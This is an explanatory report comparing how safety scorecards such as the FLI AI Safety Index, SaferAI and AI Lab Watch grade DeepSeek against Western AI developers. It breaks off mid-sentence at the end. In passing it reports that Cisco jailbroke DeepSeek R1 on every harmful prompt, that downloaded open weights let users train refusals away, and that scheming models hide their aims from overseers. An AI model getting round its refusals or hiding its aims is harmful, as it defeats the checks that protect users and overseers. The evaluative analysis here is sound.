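# How independent scorecards have rated DeepSeek's safety practices against Western AI developers

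## DeepSeek and the organisations that rate AI developers

DeepSeek is a Chinese company based in Hangzhou that builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. Several outside organisations now grade it on safety alongside Western developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They mostly grade a developer's conduct, meaning whether it looks for dangers in its models before release, how much it tells the public, and what it has promised to do if it finds any dangers.

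The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes a prominent scorecard called the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades each developer. DeepSeek first appeared in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that July, with an F (0.37, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0). It rose to a D (1.02) in the December 2025 edition and fell back to an F (0.47) in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. A company's grade could move like this without any change in its safety practices if the panel, the questions or the models had changed, so it helps to know which models DeepSeek had available at each date and who graded it.

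### The company and its models

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit at High-Flyer, a hedge fund he co-founded, and he still controls it. His stake was 67.4% in November 2026, down from 81.65% in June, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The company held its first funding round that summer. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* puts Liang's stake before that round at nearly 90%. He kept control because most outside backers paid into a limited partnership that he manages, and investors had to agree to keep their stakes for five years. A government-backed AI fund instead put about $150 million directly into the company. More state-backed institutions joined a larger round that October, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s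 $16 Billion Funding*. The panel's evidence for its latest grade stops at 3 June 2026, so all three grades describe a company whose ownership gave Liang almost complete control.

DeepSeek became famous for R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) presented R1 as a match for OpenAI's o1. The company then released new models every few months. The dates below come from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) and are shown alongside the editions of the AI Safety Index.

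| Model | Release date | Position relative to the Index |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | Before evidence-gathering for the July 2025 edition began on 24 March |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Inside that evidence window, which closed on 24 June |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Between the July and December 2025 editions |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Same month as the December 2025 edition |
| V4 (preview) | 24 April 2026 | Before the 3 June cut-off for the July 2026 edition |
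| V4-Pro (general release) | 13 August 2026 | After the July 2026 edition |
| V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | After the July 2026 edition |

Some of these pairings are approximate. R1-0528 was less than a month old when the evidence window closed in June 2025, so much of the outside testing available to that panel probably used the original R1. V3.2 came out so close to the December edition that the grade more likely reflects V3.1 or the experimental V3.2-Exp of 29 September. The V4 available in June 2026 was a preview. When DeepSeek released the official V4-Flash at the end of July, it kept the architecture and size and redid only the post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers and what it refuses. Safety test results for the April version may therefore not apply to the July one, though both are called V4-Flash.

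Model names can also make behaviour tests hard to compare. Requests to DeepSeek's servers for "deepseek-reasoner" went to R1 in January 2025, R1-0528 from late May, V3.1 from August, V3.2 from December and V4-Flash from April 2026. Two researchers who ran the same test under that name a few months apart could have tested different models.

They could avoid this by downloading the model, because DeepSeek releases its models with *open weights*. Anyone can download a model's weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training, and use them to run or modify the model. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard licence that allows almost any use, including commercial use. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports the same licence for V4.1-Flash, so DeepSeek has continued this practice since taking on outside investors.

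Open weights matter for safety because the developer cannot take them back. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers sells access through an API, a programming interface that it can monitor and shut off. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a hostile commentary from a Washington think tank, relies heavily on this difference. It argues that Western companies can watch for misuse through their APIs, while anyone who has downloaded DeepSeek's model can alter its safety mechanisms. The commentary is right about downloaded models but oversimplifies when it presents this as a contrast between China and the West. Meta has also released open weights, and in 2025 the Future of Life Institute was urging it to invest in tamper-resistant safeguards for such models.

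DeepSeek's own app combines the model with a safety layer. In November 2026 DeepSeek began offering developers a version of this layer as an option in its API. When it is switched on, the service checks both the input and the model's output, and returns a refusal marker if it finds a risk. People who run the downloaded weights on their own computers don't have this service. The safety of V4.1-Flash can therefore differ between the app, the API and the download.

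### Practices and behaviour

Much of what the raters look for takes the form of documents and tests with names of their own.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on severe risks, setting out which risks it tracks, the thresholds at which it acts and what it then does. A typical clause might commit the company to delaying a model's release if tests show that the model could guide an untrained person through making a known biological weapon, until the company has safeguards against that use. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had a framework, and DeepSeek had published none. A company can rewrite its own framework, however, and the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold.

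To know whether a model has reached such a threshold, a developer runs a *dangerous-capability evaluation*, a test of whether the model could help with severe harm such as a biological attack or a cyberattack. Testers try to draw out the most the model can do, and the more careful ones test it with its safeguards removed. The most demanding version is a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model adds to people's ability to do harm. Refusal tests are different because they measure whether a chatbot will go along with a harmful request, not how much it could help. For a company that releases open weights, the capability evaluation arguably matters more, because users can train the refusals away and keep the capability.

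A *model card*, which some companies call a system card, is the document a developer releases with a model to report its properties and the tests it went through. A card may give hundreds of pages to dangerous capabilities or list only benchmark scores in mathematics. DeepSeek's *Transparency* page offers technical reports and model cards for its released models, but the existence of a card is little evidence that anyone looked for dangers.

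A *practice rating* is a score for what a company does, publishes or promises, such as frameworks, evaluations and cards. *Measured behaviour* is how the model performs on a test, for instance the share of harmful requests it refuses. A company can do well on one and badly on the other, as an invented example shows.

A rating of developers' safety practices and a test of their chatbots can rank the same two firms in opposite order without either being wrong. Suppose a firm called Alder publishes a forty-page safety framework. Before each release, it pays outside biologists to test whether the model will help with weapons, and it publishes their findings in the model card. Yet its chatbot complies with 60 of 100 harmful requests disguised as scenes from a novel. A second firm, Birch, publishes nothing but a download link, and outsiders don't know whether it employs any safety researchers.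 Its chatbot complies with 5 of the same 100 requests. Alder would score far higher than Birch on safety practices and far lower on the chatbot test.

Which result matters depends on the decision. A school choosing a chatbot this week should care about the 60 and the 5. A government worried about the next, much more capable model has more reason to look at practices, because Birch's good result could be luck or a by-product of training choices that Birch will drop next year. Outsiders would have no warning. But practice ratings also have a weakness, because documents are easy to write. Alder could have written its forty pages mainly to impress the raters.

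The AI Safety Index mostly rates developers' practices, but one of its six graded areas, Current Harms, covers what the institute calls "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". That area draws on outside tests of the models, such as Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark and attempts by the technology company Cisco to get past the models' refusals. A developer's overall grade therefore partly reflects measured behaviour, and if the grades agree with a behaviour test, the reason may be that the test was used in the grading.

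### Who does the rating

The Future of Life Institute describes itself as an independent non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from transformative technologies, especially AI. Its largest donation came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in 2021. For the Index, the institute gathers evidence on each company from public sources and a questionnaire, and the outside panel grades the companies.

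The institute also campaigns on AI policy. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. This is awkward because the Index includes an *indicator* (a single item of evidence) on companies' lobbying over AI safety regulation, a dispute in which the institute itself takes part. Some panellists are campaigners too. Sneha Revanur, for example, founded and runs Encode, a youth-led group that advocates AI regulation.

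An organisation that wants stricter rules has a motive to present the whole industry as reckless, which would lower every company's grade. It has less obvious reason to rate DeepSeek below OpenAI, so this motive is probably not a great concern for DeepSeek's grade in particular. A more relevant bias would come from the choice of questions, if they happened to suit companies that follow American or British disclosure practices.

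SaferAI is a non-profit research organisation in Paris, founded by Siméon Campos. It scores developers' safety frameworks on risk management, including whether a company has turned a vague tolerance for risk into a measurable threshold. SaferAI also carried out the analysis behind the safety-framework part of the July 2025 Index, so if SaferAI and the Index both rate a company's framework as poor, the second rating adds limited independent evidence.

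The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an academic project led from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that people adapt to many uses. The project's team counts which facts a developer discloses about how it built a model, what the model can do and how people use it. Only some of these facts concern safety, so a company that disclosed a lot about a dangerous model could score higher than one that disclosed nothing about a harmless model.

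AI Lab Watch, the smallest of the four, is a website where one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, scores developers on what they do to avert extreme risks from AI. He chooses and weights the criteria himself, so the scorecard is easy to interpret as one informed person's opinion but less useful as a check on the others.

These raters cannot inspect companies themselves, so they rely on what developers publish. The Future of Life Institute also uses the answers companies choose to give to a questionnaire. A developer that tests its models thoroughly but doesn't disclose it will look to the raters much like one that never tests. This limitation applies to every company on the scorecards, but it most affects those that publish least.

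The institute's first AI Safety Index, published in December 2024, covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now Z.ai. It did not include DeepSeek, which few people outside the field had heard of until R1 came out weeks later. The institute added DeepSeek in July 2025. It said it selected developers on the performance of their leading models, and it pointed to DeepSeek's efficient training methods and growing influence in Chinese AI. It did not cite safety conduct, so neither DeepSeek's absence in 2024 nor its inclusion in 2025 counts for or against the company. The F that DeepSeek received in July 2025 was its first grade in the index.

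## The expert panel's failing grade of July 2025

Four of the six scores behind that F were zeros. More than half of DeepSeek's few points came from a part of the Index where the reviewers had almost no information about the company. The way the Index turns evidence into a grade helps explain both facts.

### How the Index makes a grade

The Future of Life Institute sorts its evidence into six *domains* and grades each separately. Risk Assessment covers the tests a company runs on its current models. Current Harms covers how those models do on outside safety tests, plus watermarking and user privacy. Safety Frameworks covers published policies on severe risks, and Existential Safety covers plans and research for keeping control of future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Governance & Accountability covers legal structure, lobbying and the treatment of whistleblowers. Information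 Sharing covers openness about products, risks and incidents. Each domain has four to eight indicators, and the full report lists 33 in total. The institute's two-page summary, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), gives the total as 34, which looks like a mistake.

The institute's staff gathered evidence between 24 March and 24 June 2025, mostly from what companies had published, but also from benchmark results and press reports. On 28 May they emailed each company a 34-question survey on things developers rarely publish, such as their whistleblowing policies and the outside testing they arrange before a release. The companies had just under three weeks to reply. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai did, but DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not.

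The staff then arranged all this into *grading sheets*, tables of the evidence on each company for each indicator, and sent them to six reviewers, who had until 9 July to submit grades. Four are academics who work on AI: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Tegan Maharaj. The other two, Jessica Newman and Sneha Revanur, work on AI policy. Each reviewer graded the domains that matched their expertise, giving every company a letter from A+ to F. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators, so a reviewer could give one more weight than all the others in its domain.

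Reviewers graded each company against a written standard for each letter, not against the other companies. In Risk Assessment, for example, an A requires very high confidence that the company would detect dangerous capabilities in time to prevent significant harm, while an F means it has "no credible basis" for detecting them.

The letters convert to numbers on the scale American universities use for grade averages. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores, counting each domain equally.

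| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta | Z.ai | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 2.5 (C+) | 2.2 (C) | 1.8 (C-) | 0 (F) | 1.0 (D) | 0.35 (F) | 0 (F) |
| Current Harms | 2.8 (B-) | 3.0 (B) | 2.5 (C+) | 1.5 (D+) | 1.65 (D+) | 1.0 (D) | 0.85 (D-) |
| Safety Frameworks | 2.15 (C) | 2.0 (C) | 1.5 (D+) | 1.5 (D+) | 1.5 (D+) | 0 (F) | 0 (F) |
| Existential Safety | 1.0 (D) | 0.67 (F) | 0.77 (D-) | 0.23 (F) | 0.33 (F) | 0 (F) | 0 (F) |
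| Governance & Accountability | 3.7 (A-) | 1.7 (C-) | 1.0 (D) | 1.85 (C-) | 0.85 (D-) | 1.35 (D+) | 1.35 (D+) |
| Information Sharing | 3.7 (A-) | 3.0 (B) | 3.0 (B) | 2.3 (C+) | 1.0 (D) | 1.0 (D) | 0 (F) |
| Overall | 2.64 (C+) | 2.10 (C) | 1.76 (C-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.06 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 0.37 (F) |

For DeepSeek the calculation is short:

(0 + 0.85 + 0 + 0 + 1.35 + 0) ÷ 6 = 2.20 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.37

The institute seems to convert scores to letters by treating each letter's value as a minimum. Anthropic's 2.64 is therefore a C+, although it is closer to a B-, and any score below 0.7 is an F. DeepSeek's grade for Current Harms is a D in the report's summary table but a D- in the table for that domain. The D- is almost certainly right, because DeepSeek's 0.85 is below the 1.0 needed for a D, and Meta's 0.85 in governance is a D- in both the summary and domain tables. DeepSeek's overall score is the same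 either way.

The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, but the published scores suggest that very few people graded each domain. In every domain except Existential Safety, all seven scores are multiples of 0.05, as the average of two letter grades always is. Four reviewers would probably have produced some scores that weren't. If there were two, DeepSeek's 1.35 for governance could be the average of a C- and a D. Small differences between companies within a domain therefore mean little. The overall F is more reliable, because DeepSeek needed a total of 4.2 points across the six domains for a D- and received 2.2.

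### What lay behind the four zeros

For Risk Assessment, the Future of Life Institute looked for evaluations of four dangerous capabilities in each company's leading model. These were help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its overseers. The staff entered "None" for all four in R1's case. DeepSeek's 22-page technical report had nothing on safety evaluations, while Anthropic's 122-page model card for Claude 4 had 36 pages on severe risks.

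The staff also found no outside safety testing of DeepSeek's models before release and no bug bounty scheme to pay people who report harmful model behaviour. Other companies shared some of these gaps. Only Anthropic had run a human uplift trial, and none of the seven companies had commissioned an independent review of its own safety evaluations. The staff told reviewers that Chinese rules require a government-supervised security assessment of public AI services, but that the draft standard companies use to prepare for it no longer mentioned frontier risks, the severe risks this domain covers.

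DeepSeek got a zero for Safety Frameworks because it had published no framework, which is an automatic F under the written standard. Z.ai also got a zero, although it had promised a framework at an international summit in Seoul.

In Existential Safety, the staff searched DeepSeek's websites, papers and public statements but found no strategy for controlling very advanced AI and no plan for monitoring its models during internal use. They also counted publications since 2023 on technical safety research relevant to extreme risks. Anthropic had 32, Google DeepMind 28, OpenAI 12 and Meta 6, while DeepSeek, xAI and Z.ai had none. DeepSeek's open weights counted in its favour because they let outside safety researchers study the model closely, but it still scored zero in this domain. That score did little to separate DeepSeek from its competitors, since no company got above a D and matching Anthropic's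 score here would have added only 0.17 to DeepSeek's overall score.

Information Sharing lowered DeepSeek's grade far more. DeepSeek did not disclose its chatbot's system prompt, the instructions the company gives the model before a user types anything, or publish a detailed account of how it wanted its models to behave. The staff also recorded that the company and its leaders did not discuss extreme risks from AI, and cited a Reuters report that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to engage with the media without approval. If the report is right, DeepSeek was not entirely free to discuss those risks publicly.

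Ignoring the survey can't alone explain DeepSeek's zero, because Anthropic ignored it too and got an A-. Z.ai is a closer comparison. It had the same gaps as DeepSeek on system prompts and intended behaviour, and the same legal duties in China to report incidents, yet it scored 1.0. Unlike DeepSeek, it had answered the survey and joined an industry working group on security norms, and its leaders had signed public statements on catastrophic risk. These steps may not make a model safer, but they help outsiders hold the company accountable.

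### Where the 2.2 points came from

DeepSeek earned 0.85 for Current Harms. The panel singled it out for particularly high failure rates under attack. In one test, Cisco got past R1's refusals on every harmful prompt it tried. Reviewers also criticised DeepSeek, Meta and Z.ai for releasing their full weights, but gave them credit for this on privacy, since users can run the models on their own machines without sending their data to anyone. DeepSeek otherwise did badly on privacy because it trained on users' conversations by default.

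The 1.35 for governance is much harder to explain. It makes up 61% of DeepSeek's total, and the Future of Life Institute gave no reason for it. The grading sheets contain almost nothing that could justify it. They describe DeepSeek as a for-profit company with none of the legal commitments to a public mission that Anthropic and xAI had. The institute's staff found no whistleblowing policy, so they gave DeepSeek 0 out of 10 on every item in their analysis of such policies, and they wrote "None" under its record on whistleblowers.

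DeepSeek most likely scored as high as 1.35 because it had no known bad record. Reviewers put significant weight on lobbying, and they marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for opposing AI safety laws. They also flagged past retaliation against employees at Google DeepMind and Meta. For DeepSeek, the staff had found no public information on lobbying and no whistleblowing cases. Z.ai had almost the same entries and also received 1.35, which fits this explanation. Both Chinese companies scored higher than Google DeepMind (1.0) and Meta (0.85).

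This result is strange. The lobbying entries all concerned European or American legislation, which a company in Hangzhou had less reason to lobby on. A company that reveals little about its internal affairs will also rarely have a documented case of retaliation. Nothing in the reviewers' published comments suggests that they were instead making allowances for a different legal system. If they had treated the missing information as a failure, as they did in Risk Assessment, DeepSeek's overall score would have been 0.14.

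### How xAI got a D with the same zero for testing

xAI also scored 0 on Risk Assessment. The institute's staff could find no model card for its Grok 3 model, and xAI's announcement reported no safety evaluations. It still finished on 1.23, a D. Across the other five domains, xAI collected 5.18 more points than DeepSeek. Information Sharing accounts for 2.30 of these and Safety Frameworks for 1.50, with 0.65 from Current Harms, 0.50 from governance and 0.23 from Existential Safety.

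The two biggest gaps largely reflect what the companies had published. xAI had released a draft safety framework of about 2,000 words, and the panel gave it 1.5, the same score it gave the finished frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta. Reviewers also gave xAI credit for publishing Grok's system prompts. It did so in May 2025 in response to a public embarrassment, when a change that it blamed on an employee led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

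They also gave xAI credit for answering the survey, even though its answers were not reassuring. xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing for dangerous capabilities before releasing Grok 3, and it listed the equivalent of four full-time technical staff on its safety teams. Outsiders had no comparable information about DeepSeek, which might have had more safety staff than xAI or none.

If DeepSeek had published a draft framework worth 1.5 and matched xAI's 2.3 for Information Sharing, its total would have risen from 2.20 to 6.00 and its overall score to 1.00, a D, without any new safety tests. Disclosure also seems to have affected grades near the top of the table. In the institute's press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, Hardin (2025) attributed OpenAI's rise to second place partly to greater transparency, including the information it had shared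 for the Index.

There is a reasonable case for rewarding such disclosure, because outsiders can catch a company breaking a framework it has published, and researchers can use a published system prompt to check what the company has told its model to do. But the gap between DeepSeek's F and xAI's D is weak evidence that xAI was more careful about finding dangers in its models, since the panel gave both companies zero on that question.

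### What the Index asked DeepSeek to do

The Future of Life Institute suggested ways for each company to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". It made three requests of DeepSeek:

- fix R1's extreme vulnerability to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get round a model's refusals, before the next release;
- do more risk assessment and publish the evaluations in upcoming model cards;
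- develop and publish a comprehensive safety framework.

It also asked all seven companies for a first concrete plan, however imperfect, for controlling the very advanced AI they hoped to build.

The institute made the same request about risk assessment, in the same words, to DeepSeek, xAI, Meta and Z.ai. Only DeepSeek received the request about jailbreaks, which would probably have taken more than modest effort to meet. The institute published the report on 17 July, and DeepSeek released V3.1 five weeks later. Stronger refusals would also have done little about downloaded copies, because DeepSeek had no safeguards to stop users from training the refusals away. The institute asked Meta for such safeguards but did not ask DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's entry on this point was just as bad.

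None of the three requests focused mainly on Information Sharing, where DeepSeek also scored zero. Answering the next survey and publishing the chatbot's system prompt would have been among the easiest ways for the company to improve its grade.

### Telling non-disclosure from inaction

The Future of Life Institute admits that, because companies control what they disclose, it is "difficult to distinguish between poor transparency and poor implementation". It tried to limit the problem through its choice of indicators, leaving out spending on protecting model weights from theft, for example, because companies rarely disclose it. The problem still affects some of DeepSeek's zeros much more than others.

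Undisclosed safety practices would hardly affect DeepSeek's grade in Safety Frameworks, since that domain grades published policies. A private policy might still guide DeepSeek's staff, but nobody outside could tell whether the company was following it. The case is even clearer in Information Sharing, which penalizes the lack of disclosure itself. In Existential Safety, the count of research papers includes only published work, though DeepSeek could have had an unpublished strategy for controlling advanced AI.

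The doubt matters most in Risk Assessment. This domain is supposed to grade the assessments a company has carried out, and an F means that the company has no credible basis for detecting dangerous capabilities. The staff had established only that DeepSeek reported no such assessments for R1, not whether it had run any.

There are good reasons to give DeepSeek a zero whether or not it tests in secret. Outsiders can't check whether a secret test was any good, or whether the company would have delayed a release because of it. Giving companies the benefit of the doubt would also reward them for hiding bad results. The panel seems to have taken roughly this view of Z.ai, which claimed in its survey response to have tested its model in at least three high-risk areas after training it specifically for dangerous tasks. The staff found no published results from such tests, and Z.ai got 0.35. A similar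 claim probably wouldn't have earned DeepSeek much more. Still, the zero is best read as a judgment that DeepSeek has given outsiders no reason for confidence, which doesn't imply that it never tests for dangers.

Scores could also be too high, because the institute could not verify what companies told it and had to assume that their official reports were truthful. A company could gain points by exaggerating its testing, while companies got no credit for tests they did not disclose. Both errors favour companies that publish a lot, and DeepSeek published the least about safety of the companies graded.

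However, they are not enough to explain the F. Even if DeepSeek had tested R1 as thoroughly as Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had published everything in time to earn the same 1.8 for Risk Assessment, it would still have received an F. With its other scores unchanged, its total would have been 4.0 and its overall score 0.67.

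## SaferAI's criteria and a company with no framework to score

DeepSeek received a zero, an F, for Safety Frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 Index because it had not published a safety framework. The Institute relied on analysis by SaferAI for that part of the Index. In its own ratings that summer, SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of five leading companies but left out DeepSeek, which had no framework to rate.

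### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI released its first ratings in October 2024, and Chow (2024) reported that xAI did worst. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI staff describe an early version of the system, which graded companies out of 5. They considered a score above 4 strong risk management and found that every company was still far from that.

In its first round, SaferAI looked at everything a company had made public, including model cards and research papers. It later rated only safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a longer study by SaferAI's staff, gives three reasons for the change. A framework is a standing commitment, while a model card may only describe what a company did once. Large companies also publish much more than small ones, which could bias the scores in their favour.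 Finally, model cards vary in depth, even within one company.

These are good reasons, but the change mattered a lot for companies like DeepSeek. SaferAI could have rated DeepSeek on R1's technical report under the old rules, presumably very badly, but the new rules left it with nothing to rate.

SaferAI divides a framework into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- *risk identification*: how the company finds out what could go wrong, including dangers nobody has listed yet;
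- *risk analysis and evaluation*: how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that a model had gone past that level;
- *risk treatment*: what it will do to reduce the risk, such as protecting the model's weights from theft or blocking misuse;
- *risk governance*: who makes the decisions, who checks them and what the company tells outsiders.

Risk analysis and evaluation is the most technical criterion. In an invented example, a company sets its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, at a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that its model helps someone carry out an attack that kills a hundred people. Nobody can observe that chance directly, so the company measures what SaferAI calls a key risk indicator, such as how many steps of a laboratory task untrained people complete with the model's help. It also needs a key control indicator, which measures how well its safeguards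 work, such as the share of experts' misuse attempts they block. The company can then commit to pausing development or release if untrained people complete more than half the steps and the safeguards block less than 99% of attempts.

SaferAI breaks the four dimensions into 65 criteria and weights them by importance. One criterion is whether the company has stated the most risk it will accept in each area, for example as economic damage from cyberattacks or deaths from biological weapons. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps and 100% for an exemplary one. Saying "we may consider" pausing earns less than saying "we will" pause, because outsiders can't hold a company to a promise that leaves it free not to pause.

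In June 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 28% for risk identification, 26% for risk analysis and evaluation, 40% for risk treatment and 48% for risk governance. The overall score is the plain average:

(28 + 26 + 40 + 48) ÷ 4 = 142 ÷ 4 = 35.5, or 36% after rounding

OpenAI got 34%, Meta 26%, Google DeepMind 22% and xAI 19%, though differences of a few points mean little. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) gave Anthropic's score as 35% and Meta's as 22% when SaferAI released its ratings on 17 July. Meta's four-point drop within weeks more likely came from SaferAI revising its scoring than from any change at Meta.

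The scores are low partly because SaferAI sets a high standard. It adapted its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, and it describes the criteria as an aspiration rather than what AI companies can already do. Anthropic's score of 36% therefore doesn't mean that it does about a third of what a reasonable AI company would.

A high score wouldn't prove that a company was safe, because SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could set a danger threshold far too high and still get credit for having one. It could also ignore its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. xAI's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds.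 Grok 4 exceeded them on tests of cyberattack skills, and xAI removed them from the final framework that August.

### The twelve companies in the larger study

The longer study covers twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. In its third version, the scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

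| Company | SaferAI, June 2025 | Stelling and colleagues, version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 34% | 33% |
| Meta | 26% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 20% |
| xAI | 19% | 16% |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | Not rated |

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score, using the usual weights, if it matched the highest mark any of the twelve had earned on each criterion. The result was 51%, almost three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use.

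Companies could improve most in governance, where a company that adopted all the best existing practices would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. In risk analysis and evaluation, such a company would score only 28%, the same as OpenAI does now. Companies can borrow governance practices, such as independent audits, from other industries, but the researchers suggest that methods for analysing AI risks may still need to be developed.

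Even the published frameworks have large gaps. No company scored above 10% on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Only Anthropic had documented a role resembling a dedicated executive risk officer. DeepSeek differs from these companies in having no framework, but their own policies are mostly weak.

Two SaferAI researchers did the initial scoring, dividing the dimensions between them, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. They published their reasoning for all 780 judgments (twelve companies on 65 criteria), so readers who disagree with a score can find the passage behind it. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. This is an obvious conflict of interest, but it has no bearing on DeepSeek.

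SaferAI rated only companies that had promised a safety framework under the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and then published one. No Chinese company qualified. The Chinese companies Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI had promised a framework but not published one, and the same was true of Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. DeepSeek and Alibaba had done neither.

Leaving these companies out raises the industry's median score. Counting the six that broke their promise as zeros would have lowered it from 18% to 13.5%, and counting DeepSeek and Alibaba as zeros too would have lowered it to 10.5%. The published median covers only companies that have a framework, so quoting it as the typical score of a leading AI developer would be a mistake.

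### Not rated and rated zero

"Not rated" and "zero" can both follow from the same missing document, but a reader should draw different conclusions from them.

DeepSeek is absent from SaferAI's ratings only because it had published no framework to score, so its absence does not place it above or below any other developer. xAI ranked last in June 2025 with a weak policy, but that does not make it the worst of all major developers, since DeepSeek had published no policy at all.

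The Index's zero is a judgment about DeepSeek, and it lowered the company's overall score. Treating the domain as unrated would have raised that score only from 0.37 to 0.44 (2.20 points averaged over five domains instead of six), which is still an F.

SaferAI's percentages measure how well a document describes risk management. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains that a 0% means the framework doesn't mention a principle, so it would be an odd score for a company with no framework. But leaving companies out lets them avoid a bad score by publishing nothing, an advantage the Index removes. Cohere published a framework and came last with 8%, while DeepSeek published nothing and received no score.

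The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek another F for Safety Frameworks in December 2025 and again in July 2026. By the 2026 edition, lacking a framework no longer guaranteed an F. The institute found that DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral all had none, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- because reviewers gave them a little credit for having dedicated safety teams. xAI, which had a framework, got a D, one step higher.

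DeepSeek's F in 2026 may not have been a zero either. The institute says companies without frameworks gained some credit for signing safety commitments, though DeepSeek's can't have been the Seoul ones. DeepSeek got a D- in two domains that year and an F in the other four. The Fs can't all have been zeros, because its overall score of 0.47 requires about 2.8 points across the six domains, and two D- grades account for less than 2. The other 0.8 or more must have come from the four domains where it got an F, but the letter grades don't show which.

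SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026. DeepSeek still had no framework when the Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so unless the company published one in the following weeks, SaferAI again had nothing to score.

### How much SaferAI and the Index confirm each other

The Index's Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's assessment as the evidence for that domain, and its panel decided how to weight each part. One reviewer emphasized risk treatment and governance more, arguing that a company's understanding of risk hardly matters if nobody has the power to act on it. The institute attributed the differences between the two sets of scores to this weighting. The differences were small. The panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C and the other three companies a D+, which merged some of SaferAI's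 ranks but reversed none.

In 2026, the Future of Life Institute again used SaferAI's indicators and evidence it supplied, but the institute's own reviewers did all the scoring. They put Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues had Meta one point ahead, so the reviewers were evidently not just copying SaferAI. Still, if SaferAI's staff had overlooked an important clause in a framework or left an important question out of their criteria, the reviewers could easily have repeated the mistake. Agreement between SaferAI and the reviewers is therefore weak evidence that a framework is good or bad.

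This matters less for DeepSeek than for the Western companies, because the two organisations had no DeepSeek framework to interpret, and anyone can check whether the company has published one. They could both be wrong about how good Meta's policy is, but they are unlikely to have missed a published DeepSeek policy.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025), did score DeepSeek, ranking it last of seven companies with 1% in the version of 13 July 2025. Anthropic scored 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, and xAI and Microsoft 3% each.

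Stein-Perlman draws on any public information about what a company does, so a company doesn't need a framework to be included. He uses seven categories:

| Category | Weight | DeepSeek | xAI | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 27% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 44% |
| Preventing harm from scheming models | 21% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Doing and supporting safety research | 14% | 8% | 0% | 28% | 68% |
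| Preventing catastrophic misuse | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Preparing to protect weights and code from top-level attackers | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 35% |
| Planning for dangerous capabilities to arrive soon | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| **Weighted score** | | **1%** | **3%** | **5%** | **27%** |

DeepSeek's points come from two categories:

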